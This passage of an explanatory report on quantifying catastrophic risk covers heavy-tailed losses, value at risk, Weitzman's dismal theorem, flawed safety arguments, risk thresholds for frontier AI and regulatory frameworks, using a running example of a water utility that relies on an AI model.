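The exponent is also uncertain. With 100 recorded losses and a best estimate of 1.1, a formula in *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) implies a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 1.3. At 1.3 the average loss would be $4.3 million, and at 0.9 it would be infinite. If the analyst averages over all possible exponents, even a small chance of an exponent of 1 or less makes the average infinite. The paper points out that she can avoid this by allowing only exponents above 1, but then her finite answer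 depends partly on that assumption.

Sharing losses can also raise each party's chance of a very large loss. Suppose two utilities each face a cyber loss with an exponent of 0.65 and a minimum of $1 million. Each has a 5% chance of losing more than $100 million. If they split both losses equally, the chance that each pays more than $100 million rises to over 6%, because each now shares in two possible giant losses, and half of a giant loss is often still more than $100 million. Chen and Wang report a proof that, for independent Pareto losses with exponents of 1 or less and no upper limit, sharing always raises the chance of exceeding any given amount above the minimum. Real insurers usually limit what they will pay, which avoids the problem for them but leaves the largest losses with the utility or its customers.

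### Equal averages with unequal spread

An extreme case illustrates Kaplan and Garrick's objection to averages. One hazard costs $1 million every year, and another costs $1 trillion once in a million years and nothing otherwise. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year.

Over a century, the regular loss adds up to $100 million, which a large organisation can budget for. The rare one has a 99.99% chance of costing nothing and a 0.01% chance of bankrupting whoever has to pay. An insurer with trillions of dollars could cover a million separate hazards of the rare kind and expect to pay for about one a year, so the average would be a reasonable guide. But if all million hazards came from the same fault in the same AI model, the insurer might pay nothing for centuries and then have to pay for all of them at once.

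If the water utility has only $200 million and the law lets it go bankrupt, it can lose no more than $200 million in the $500 million disaster. The disaster then adds $40,000 a year to the utility's expected loss and $60,000 a year to everyone else's. A manager who considered only the utility's accounts would refuse to pay $50,000 a year for the mechanical lock, although it prevents an expected $100,000 of harm a year. The manager's mistake is leaving out other people's losses, and giving catastrophes extra weight would correct that only indirectly.

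### Exceedance curves and tail measures

The most direct way to show spread is to print Kaplan and Garrick's exceedance curve, which shows how often losses reach or exceed each size. The area under the curve is the expected loss. The utility's curve has two steps, so the area consists of two rectangles:

(2.0002 × $20,000) + (0.0002 × $499.98 million) = $140,000 a year

The second rectangle is so long and thin that the disaster is easy to overlook on an ordinary graph. Analysts usually put both axes on logarithmic scales, which turn a Pareto distribution into a straight line with a slope of −α. A steep line is not a sign of safety unless its slope is steeper than −1, because otherwise the area under the curve on ordinary axes is infinite.

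Banks often summarise the curve with two other numbers. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that they expect not to exceed in a stated share of periods, such as 99% of years. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the remaining worst periods. If the utility's ordinary errors occur independently, its figures are:

| Share of years | Value at risk | Conditional value at risk |
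|---|---|---|
| 95% | $100,000 | $2.1 million |
| 99% | $120,000 | $10.1 million |
| 99.9% | $160,000 | $100 million |
| 99.99% | $500 million | $500 million |

The 99% value at risk is $120,000, the cost of six ordinary errors. The disaster has a 0.02% chance of occurring in any year, so it affects value at risk only at confidence levels above 99.98%. If the disaster cost $50 billion instead of $500 million, the 99% value at risk would stay the same, but the conditional value at risk would rise to about $1 billion.

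Value at risk is misleading for the two hazards with equal average losses. At the 99% level, it is $1 million for the hazard that costs $1 million every year and zero for the trillion-dollar hazard. Conditional value at risk reverses the order, at $1 million for the first and $100 million for the second.

Conditional value at risk is the better measure of a rare catastrophe, but it is no more reliable than the probability used to calculate it. If the utility's disaster happened once in 500 years instead of once in 5,000, the 99% conditional value at risk would be about $100 million instead of $10.1 million. Chen and Wang note that conditional value at risk is also infinite whenever the average loss is infinite, whereas value at risk is always finite. For losses like those in cyber incidents, an analyst may have to choose between a finite measure that leaves out the worst cases and one that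 is infinite unless she sets an upper limit on losses.

SaferAI's cyber models produce statements of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages". Murray and colleagues explain that their simulations cover the experts' uncertainty about average values, not the variation in actual outcomes, so these statements are not points on an exceedance curve, although they look like them. If every expert agreed that the water utility's expected loss was $140,000, the simulation would show a loss of $140,000 every time. The utility would actually lose less than half of that in about six years out of seven, and would very occasionally lose $500 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses are heavy-tailed, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

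Touzet and colleagues describe six levels of risk analysis, taken from work by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, that help show how these measures relate. At the lowest level, an analyst only identifies the hazard. Higher levels add a worst case, then plausible upper bounds, then a single best estimate such as expected loss, then a full exceedance curve, and finally a family of curves like Kaplan and Garrick's. A higher-level analysis isn't necessarily more accurate, since a curve based on guesses may be worse than an average based on good data.

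### Whether ruin deserves extra weight

A decision-maker who has seen the whole curve may still want to count a $500 million loss as more than 500 times as bad as a $1 million loss. One reason is that money matters more to people who have less of it. In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring the value of wealth by its logarithm. On this measure, for a utility company with $600 million, losing $500 million would be about 1,070 times as bad as losing $1 million, and losing all $600 million would be infinitely bad.

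Ruin also removes the chance to recover. An organisation that survives its losses can average them over many years, but one with a 1% yearly chance of ruin has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, however profitable its good years are. A country can rebuild a waterworks with money from elsewhere, but if everyone on Earth died, nobody would be left to rebuild anything.

Some industries treat certain accidents as unacceptable without calculating how likely they are. Touzet and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes further and doesn't accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the worst harms from advanced AI, but admit that these are hard to provide because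 current models are opaque. The water utility can get such a guarantee from its mechanical lock, which works whatever the assistant recommends.

The case against giving large accidents extra weight is strongest when the harm is measured in lives. Suppose one safeguard would prevent ten accidents a year that each kill one person. Another, at the same price, would remove a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people. The first would save ten lives a year on average, and the second five. Under a rule that counted N deaths as N to the power 1.5, preventing the large accident would score about 35 times higher. An official who followed that rule would let five more people die each year, on average, and each of them would lose as much as a victim of the large accident.

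An accident that kills 5,000 people in one place often does more than 5,000 times the harm of a single death, because it may overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community. Supporters of the rule could cite this to justify giving large accidents extra weight, but the analyst can add this harm to the consequence. If she also applies the extra weight, she counts the same harm twice.

Much of the concern about irreversible harm also fits within an ordinary expected-value calculation. Suppose the utility could save $200,000 a year by scrapping its manual controls and relying on the assistant, but there is a 10% chance that the assistant is unreliable and would do $1.5 million of damage a year. Over ten years, scrapping the controls now has an expected benefit of $2 million minus $1.5 million, or $500,000. If a year's trial would show whether the assistant is reliable, the utility could keep the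 controls for that year and scrap them only if it is. The expected benefit of waiting is 90% of nine years' savings, or $1.62 million. An expected-value calculation will capture this advantage as long as the analyst includes waiting among the options, rather than comparing only scrapping the controls now with never scrapping them.

Special weights therefore have a smaller role. They are reasonable for an organisation's own bankruptcy and perhaps for the end of humanity, which no later generation could repair. For accidents between those extremes, it is usually clearer to describe and estimate the additional harm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, avoid the dispute by observing that on either view a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss. A decision-maker averse to catastrophe can then treat expected loss as a minimum, which may already be enough to justify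 a safeguard.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A correctly calculated expected loss already includes catastrophes, and they may dominate it. The utility's disaster happens only once in 5,000 years but accounts for 71% of its expected loss. Averages therefore don't always understate catastrophes, as some critics claim they do. The opposite problem can also occur, because an extremely large harm can dominate the calculation at almost any probability.

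Suppose someone suggests that the assistant could set off a chain of events that kills all 8 billion people on Earth, and puts the chance at one in 10 billion a year. At FEMA's $12.5 million per life, the loss would be $100 quadrillion, so this scenario would add $10 million a year to the expected loss, about 70 times the utility's existing total of $140,000. No feasible test could show that the chance is lower, and the person needs no evidence to say that it isn't zero. If the utility accepted the figure, it would spend its safety budget on this scenario and neglect burst mains.

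The St. Petersburg game is a centuries-old version of this problem. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. Yet Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than $20 to play. Bernoulli solved the original game by measuring a prize's value by its logarithm, which makes the expected value finite, but in other games the prizes grow so fast that even their logarithms have an infinite average.

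A limit on the prize works better. If the bank can pay no more than about $1.07 billion, the expected prize falls to $31. Similarly, an analyst can set a maximum value on harm, so that a small enough probability of it no longer matters. The maximum is hard to justify. If it is low enough to solve the problem, two catastrophes of very different sizes may count as equally bad.

Another response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million a year. This is practical, but splitting a hazard can change the result, as it can with a risk matrix. An analyst who divided a one-in-100,000 risk into 100 scenarios of one in 10 million each would ignore all of it.

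A better reply challenges the number. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do that, so the two expected losses cancel. The utility could say the same to the person who claims the assistant might end humanity. If he can't explain why using the assistant is more dangerous than leaving the operators without it, his one in 10 billion shouldn't affect the decision.

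This reply is less useful once there is a plausible mechanism. Someone who describes how an AI model could help an attacker make a dangerous virus has given a reason to think that releasing the model is riskier than withholding it. The risks then no longer cancel out, even if the probability is very small and uncertain. The analyst must examine the mechanism and the evidence for each step, and she can't dismiss the scenario just because its expected loss is inconveniently large.

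### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that careful science does not remove the problem of the tail for climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) started with 22 studies of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Taken together, they suggested about a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. These figures illustrate his argument but are not current estimates, because the studies came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

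The high values come from feedback, in which warming causes changes that lead to more warming. If g is the strength of the feedback, then

warming = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − g)

Warming of 10°C corresponds to a g of 0.88. Weitzman then added 0.067 for greenhouse gases that a warmer climate would release from soils, including thawing permafrost. This raises g to 0.947 and the warming to 22.6°C. When g is close to 1, a small error in g therefore greatly changes the estimated warming. For his main example, Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

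His general argument is that even if outcomes follow a bell curve, an observer has to estimate its width from limited experience. Allowing for a curve wider than it looks makes the observer's own distribution heavy-tailed. More data on ordinary years do little to correct this, because they contain almost no information about conditions far outside past experience.

Weitzman combined this distribution with the standard economic assumption that losing a given amount of income hurts more the poorer people are. He found that the expected value of a little extra consumption in the future became infinite. This result, called the dismal theorem, implies that society should give up almost everything it has now to protect itself.

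Weitzman did not recommend giving up everything, and got a finite answer by putting a finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as FEMA puts a value on a life. But the answer depended heavily on that value, which nobody knows. With a light-tailed distribution, an analyst can leave out outcomes beyond some extreme and still have a good approximation. Weitzman argued that she can't be sure of this with a heavy tail, so she has to include extremely unlikely outcomes before a simulation's result is credible.

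#### Nordhaus's criticism

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that heavy tails are not enough to produce the theorem. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simplified model in which two numbers matter: how fast the harm grows as consumption falls towards zero, and how fast the probability shrinks. The effect of each further halving of consumption shows what happens:

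| | Harm | Probability | Contribution to expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's finite example | 2.8 times as large | 5.7 times as small | Halves |
| Nordhaus's infinite example | 5.7 times as large | 4 times as small | Grows by 41% |

Both examples have heavy tails, but the total is infinite only in the second, because the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks.

Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. It would imply that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however unlikely the asteroid was, even at odds of one in 10 to the power 1,000,000. He thinks it more realistic to treat such an outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad, because societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

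He also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If no affordable policy could stop the worst asteroids, their contribution to expected harm would not affect what governments should do. Finally, he argues that evidence from the ancient climate puts an upper limit on how strongly temperature can respond, and that past economic disasters don't appear to have a heavy enough tail for the theorem to apply. He concludes that nobody has yet found a real case where the theorem applies, but analysts should keep looking.

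Nordhaus's objection to the infinite expected loss is persuasive, because that result depends on how the harm function behaves in conditions nobody has experienced. His evidence from the past is weaker, since Weitzman argued that past experience reveals little about such conditions. In a later reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The basic idea holds even if the expected loss is finite, because the estimate can still depend mostly on where the analyst stops counting extreme outcomes.

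Nordhaus suggests a practical test of whether the tail of rare catastrophes matters. Someone writing building rules for an earthquake zone might first plan for every earthquake with at least a 1% yearly chance, then repeat the analysis for 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the best rules soon stop changing, the remaining tail doesn't matter. If they change for a while and then settle, the tail matters, but there is still a best set of rules. Under the dismal theorem, the rules would keep changing no matter how rare the earthquakes included in the analysis.

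The water utility can run the same test. Suppose a lock costs $120,000 a year and would prevent only the $500 million disaster, which contributes $100,000 a year to expected loss. The lock isn't worth buying. Now suppose the utility adds a scenario, also preventable by the lock, in which a failure kills all 250,000 of its customers once in 100 million years. The loss would be about $3.1 trillion, which adds $31,000 a year to expected loss and makes the lock worth buying. Even rarer scenarios can't add losses much larger than this, because the utility has no more customers to harm. A developer whose model is used all over the world can't rely on such a low limit on its losses.

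### Probabilities that depend on an argument being right

A figure such as once in 100 million years can't come from a record of accidents. It comes from an argument, and Ord and colleagues point out that the argument may be wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for its low probability is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose engineers calculate that, with the lock in place, the disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a year. There is a 1% chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000:

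(0.000000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001

The chance of disaster is therefore about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the engineers' figure. The expected loss rises from $0.50 to $5,000 a year. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

The adjustment is small for larger probabilities. If the engineers had calculated one in 5,000, the same doubts would raise it only to about one in 4,800. Test records already limit how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate. The possibility that an argument is flawed limits this further, even for claims that don't rely on tests.

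#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its calculations contain a mistake. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because physicists of his time didn't know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

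As evidence of how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which about 1–2% of drug administrations involved the wrong dose, even though a patient's life may depend on it. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. These figures are only a rough guide to how often safety arguments are flawed. Retraction rates exclude flaws that nobody notices, but a safety team may check its work more carefully than researchers check an ordinary paper.

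Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was lower, less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in the argument doesn't always mean that the danger was greater.

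Physicists have claimed much smaller probabilities than these. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below one in 10 to the power 40. The chance of a mistake in the argument is bound to be vastly greater.

#### Objections to the adjustment

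One objection is that extra uncertainty could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but say that when the claimed probability is one in a billion, nearly any alternative is higher. A second objection is that their own argument might be wrong. They reply that even if there were a 90% chance of this, a report's estimate that they would have raised from one in a billion to one in a million should still rise to about one in 10 million.

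The weakest part of the method is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest number to estimate. In the utility's example it was a guess of one in 1,000. If it were one in a million, the final answer would be about one in 90 million instead of one in 100,000. A flawed proof that an event is nearly impossible doesn't make the event likely, and there may be other reasons to think it very rare. The formula is therefore better at showing that a claim of one in a billion is unjustified than at supplying the right number.

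The engineers can reduce the problem by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. Its first argument was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. Its second was that stable ones would lose their electric charge only if current physics was wrong. Its third was that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If the utility had two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be one in 10,000. If the chance of disaster in that case was one in 1,000, the total risk would be about one in 10 million.

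As with the utility's two operators, a second argument loses much of its benefit if it can fail for the same reason as the first, such as a faulty pressure gauge that supplied data for both. A physical test of the lock by another team would be much better evidence than a second spreadsheet calculation.

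## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The water utility's engineers could all estimate that the disaster will happen once in 5,000 years and still disagree about whether to use the assistant. To decide, they have to compare that estimate with something, such as a fixed limit, the cost of a safeguard, or the risk of running the waterworks without the assistant.

A risk threshold is a fixed limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung review the thresholds other industries use and ask whether AI developers should adopt them.

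### Limits on probability

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is a risk threshold. A manufacturer whose estimated failure rate is higher has to change the design and estimate again. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency.

The disaster follows one in a billion of the assistant's recommendations. The assistant makes about 23 recommendations an hour, so the disaster happens about once in 44 million hours of use, which is about 23 times as often as the aviation standard allows. The vendor might still claim to meet that standard by citing the rate per recommendation instead of the rate per hour.

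A limit also has to specify which dangers it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old limits. An AI developer that allowed a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from each of ten independent risks would be accepting a total yearly chance of almost 1%. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often don't explain how to combine them.

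### Limits by number of deaths

Many regulators limit each person's chance of dying from a hazard. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million a year.

If the utility's disaster killed two of its 250,000 customers, the average customer's chance of dying in it would be one in 625 million a year, far below the lower limit. But an accident that killed all 250,000 once in two million years would also pass, because each customer's chance of dying would be one in two million a year.

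Regulators therefore often set a second limit for accidents that kill many people at once. This limit can be a line on a graph like Farmer's, with deaths in place of released iodine. A plant's exceedance curve has to stay below the line.

These limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. A yearly chance of one in 10 million would be acceptable under the British limits but 100 times higher than the level the Swiss call unacceptable. The limits cover different activities, but that hardly seems enough to explain a factor of 100,000.

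Regulators can choose a limit by looking at risks people already accept (such as driving), copying another industry's limit, or weighing costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied another industry. Shipping regulators instead calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using airlines' revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

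### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries use two risk limits instead of one. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to reduce the risk further. Between the two, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, a principle that comes from a British law of 1974. This means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

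Suppose a regulator puts the utility's disaster in the middle region and counts a cost as grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the benefit. The mechanical lock prevents expected losses of $100,000 a year, so the utility would have to buy it if it cost up to $300,000 a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, the lock would be worth buying only up to $100,000 a year.

ALARP therefore favours safety, but it still depends on the estimate of how often the disaster happens. If it happened once in 50,000 years, the utility would not have to pay more than $30,000. ALARP also depends on the multiplier, and the three used in this example is invented. Critics call the principle vague and say it can lead to harmful caution and discourage innovation.

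### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

AI developers mostly set limits using capability thresholds, which don't specify a probability of harm. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon, at which the developer has to add safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues think developers should keep basing most decisions on capability thresholds, because testing an ability is much more reliable than estimating a risk. But they want developers to use risk thresholds to set the capability thresholds. A developer would first state how much risk is acceptable, then model how an ability could lead to harm, and finally find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

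For example, a government might decide that no new AI model may add more than 0.1 serious attacks on water utilities a year, or one every ten years. Fifty criminal groups each try once a year, and 0.1% of their attempts succeed without AI. Experts estimate how often the groups would succeed with help from models that can solve different shares of a hacking test:

| Test tasks the model solves | Attempts that succeed | Attacks added per year |
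|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 1% | 0.45 |

The developer would set its capability threshold at 50% and require safeguards for any model above it. For a model that solves 75% of the tasks, safeguards that prevented four out of five groups from getting any help would reduce the number of additional attacks to 0.09 a year, just within the limit.

From then on, the developer's staff only have to run the test. But the threshold is only as accurate as the estimates used to set it, and the test results would not reveal an error in those estimates. If a model that solves 50% of the tasks actually raised the success rate to 1%, the developer could release it without safeguards and add 4.5 times as many attacks as the government meant to allow.

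For this reason, Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve. If an estimate exceeded a threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of automatically cancelling the release.

#### Arguments over risk thresholds

Risk thresholds concern harm itself, so a developer that uses them is less likely to spend effort on abilities that turn out to be harmless. They can also use the same unit for different dangers. Without these thresholds, a company might accept ten times as many expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal this difference.

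A threshold chosen in advance also stops a company from deciding afterwards that a high estimate is acceptable, but it gives the company a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check the estimates, or asking separate assessors to estimate each step. Separate assessors would help, but not if they all err in the same direction. If five assessors each underestimated the probability of their step by 20%, the combined probability would be 67% too low.

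Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has more consequences than any developer can foresee or should answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that lawmakers can specify which consequences count. They might include an attack carried out with the model's help but not unemployment among people whose work the model replaces. The period covered also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes three years to develop.

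The limit also needs a baseline. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase that a model causes. They want this increase measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. But if developers measure the increase against models already on the market, the total risk can keep rising. Suppose each new model is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. After 20 releases, the chance could be two percentage points higher, even though every release stayed within the limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect and note that developers use various baselines, including their competitors' models. A limit on the total risk avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide how to divide it among companies.

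### Probabilities in developers' own frameworks

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) looks for probabilities in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, using versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it.

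The frameworks still contained judgements about likelihood. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no danger it had left unevaluated posed "a substantial amount of risk". The company left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand such AI well enough. Collman and colleagues object that a poorly understood danger may still be large. They argue that Anthropic should have excluded persuasion only if it could show that the risk was below a stated percentage.

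They also criticise frameworks that treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it shows only the least.

Developers have revised their frameworks since then, but Ziosi and colleagues still described capability thresholds as the industry's usual practice in April 2026. They found that some companies set thresholds at which they would stop a release, while others, including OpenAI, set a series of thresholds that each require further safeguards.

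OpenAI used such a ladder in September 2026 when it designated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level based on the model's abilities. The water utility would reasonably take the designation as a reason to check its defences, but could not work out from it how much more likely an attack had become. The likelihood also depends on how many attackers can use the model, which safeguards they would have to get past, and how well the utility protects itself. Two models with the same designation could pose very different risks if one company allowed only vetted users and the other let anyone download its model.

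### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that gives AI developers a way to comply with the EU AI Act. It applies to the most advanced general-purpose models and to "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. Four of its measures cover the path from an estimate to a decision:

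- Measure 3.4 requires developers to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk they identify, using methods that are at least state of the art.
- Measure 4.1 requires them to define measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached, and to explain how they use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. They must include a safety margin for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.
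- Measure 4.2 allows them to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again.
- Measure 7.2 requires a written report that justifies the decision, with details of the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Developers can meet the first requirement without giving a number. Measure 3.4 accepts a score such as "moderate", a position on a matrix such as "unlikely" and "high", or ranges of percentages and euros. A company that chose words over numerical ranges would leave readers with the same difficulties they have with any other verbal matrix.

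The tiers in Measure 4.1 must describe what the model can do and may also include risk estimates. Decisions rest mainly on capabilities and are informed by the estimates, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. Developers must take the estimates into account when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, but the measure doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

Research published in 2026 suggests that practice is still unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often lacked the safety margins the Code requires. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that experts did not agree on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a method qualifies. The Commission could settle part of this by publishing a worked example it would accept.

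### The US audit of infrastructure assessments

The United States asked for AI risk assessments of whole industries. An executive order of October 2023 gave the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors, and required new assessments every year. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the first round. It covered 17 assessments by nine agencies:

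| What the auditors looked for | Assessments out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI in the sector | 17 |
| Ways to reduce the risks | 16 |
| Likelihood of harm | 1 |
| A measure combining likelihood and impact | 0 |
| A full account of which safeguard addresses which risk | 0 |

The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. They told the auditors that they had too little time, that AI was changing quickly, and that it had produced little data. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had also given them a template that left out likelihood.

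GAO suggests that the missing risk levels were one reason the agencies failed to fully match safeguards to risks. Seven assessments matched them partly and ten not at all. An agency that lists backup systems, off switches and software testing, but doesn't know which failures are likely, can't tell a water utility which to buy first. The agencies could have given wide probability ranges for a few important scenarios, even though 90 days was too short to reasonably expect a precise probability for a whole sector.

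DHS issued a new template in August 2024, but it still didn't fully cover likelihood. In December, GAO recommended that DHS fill the gap quickly. DHS agreed and expected to issue the guidance by 31 March 2025, although the second round of assessments was due by the end of January.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that required the annual assessments. In March he ordered a review of federal infrastructure policy, and DHS says it can't develop sector assessments until part of that review is complete. According to GAO, the recommendation was still open in July 2026, and DHS expected to carry it out by 31 March 2027, two years after the original date.

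### When no single probability is defensible

The agencies were right to complain about data, and the utility has a similar problem with its disaster. Several methods allow a decision without settling on a single probability, although each still requires some judgement about what is likely.

#### Intervals and robust rules

An interval replaces a single figure with a range, and Krisper recommends such ranges in place of risk matrices. Suppose the utility's analyst will say only that the disaster happens between once in 500 years and once in 50,000 years. The expected loss from it is then between $10,000 and $1 million a year.

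As with the experts' different averages, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if the lock is cheap enough or expensive enough. At $50,000 a year, the decision to buy the lock depends on whether the disaster happens more often than once in 10,000 years. The analyst may find this easier to judge than how often the disaster happens, but it is still a question about likelihood.

If she can't answer it, the utility can use a rule that doesn't need a probability for each point in the range. One such rule looks at regret, meaning how much more an option costs than the best option would have cost in the same circumstances. The utility picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose that withdrawing the assistant would cost $300,000 a year in lost savings, after allowing for its ordinary errors:

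| Option | Yearly cost if once in 50,000 years | Yearly cost if once in 500 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it without the lock | $10,000 | $1 million | $950,000 |
| Use it with the lock | $50,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Withdraw it | $300,000 | $300,000 | $290,000 |

The rule selects the lock, which costs at most $40,000 a year more than the best choice. But this result depends on the ends of the likelihood range, which the analyst still has to judge. If she had put the upper end at once in 6,000 years instead of once in 500, the largest regret without the lock would have been about $33,000, and the rule would not have selected the lock.

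Climate and disaster planners use a broader version called robust decision making, in which they test each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. They still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Ziosi and colleagues say the method's suitability for advanced AI is largely untested.

#### Ratings of the strength of knowledge

An analyst can also rate how well supported each estimate is. She might call the evidence strong if there is plenty of relevant data, experts agree and the assumptions are sound, and weak if there is little data and experts disagree. At the utility, she might rate the evidence as strong for the frequency of ordinary errors and weak for the frequency of disasters, a difference the $140,000 total would not show.

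The rating keeps readers from assuming that all the numbers are equally reliable. It can also affect the decision by determining the safety margin. For example, a regulator might accept a well-supported estimate at half the limit but require a weakly supported one to be at most a hundredth of it. In setting that margin, the regulator would be judging how likely weakly supported estimates are to be wrong by a factor of 100.

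#### Limits on the worst case

The utility could limit the largest possible loss from a failure rather than the expected loss, so that it does not have to estimate how often the assistant will fail. For example, it might use the assistant only on equipment where no single recommendation could cause more than $1 million of damage.

The engineers are still judging likelihood when they decide what is possible. If they say that a burst main can't cost more than $1 million because a relief valve will open, they are treating a stuck valve as too unlikely to count.

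This approach suits a waterworks better than a developer of the most advanced AI because, as Collman and colleagues argue, the developer often doesn't know how bad the damage could be.

#### System-theoretic hazard analysis

System-theoretic hazard analysis treats an accident as a failure of control, not as a chain of component failures. Analysts look for ways the people and machines controlling a process could give it the wrong instructions, rather than using the failure rates in a fault tree.

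The utility's engineers would start with the harm they want to prevent, such as 250,000 people losing their water, and the condition that leads to it, such as pressure above 10 bar in an old main. They would then draw the control loop, in which the assistant advises the operator, the operator controls the pump, and a gauge shows the pressure to both the operator and the assistant.

For each instruction, they then ask how it could be dangerous:

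- The operator raises the pressure when the main can't take it.
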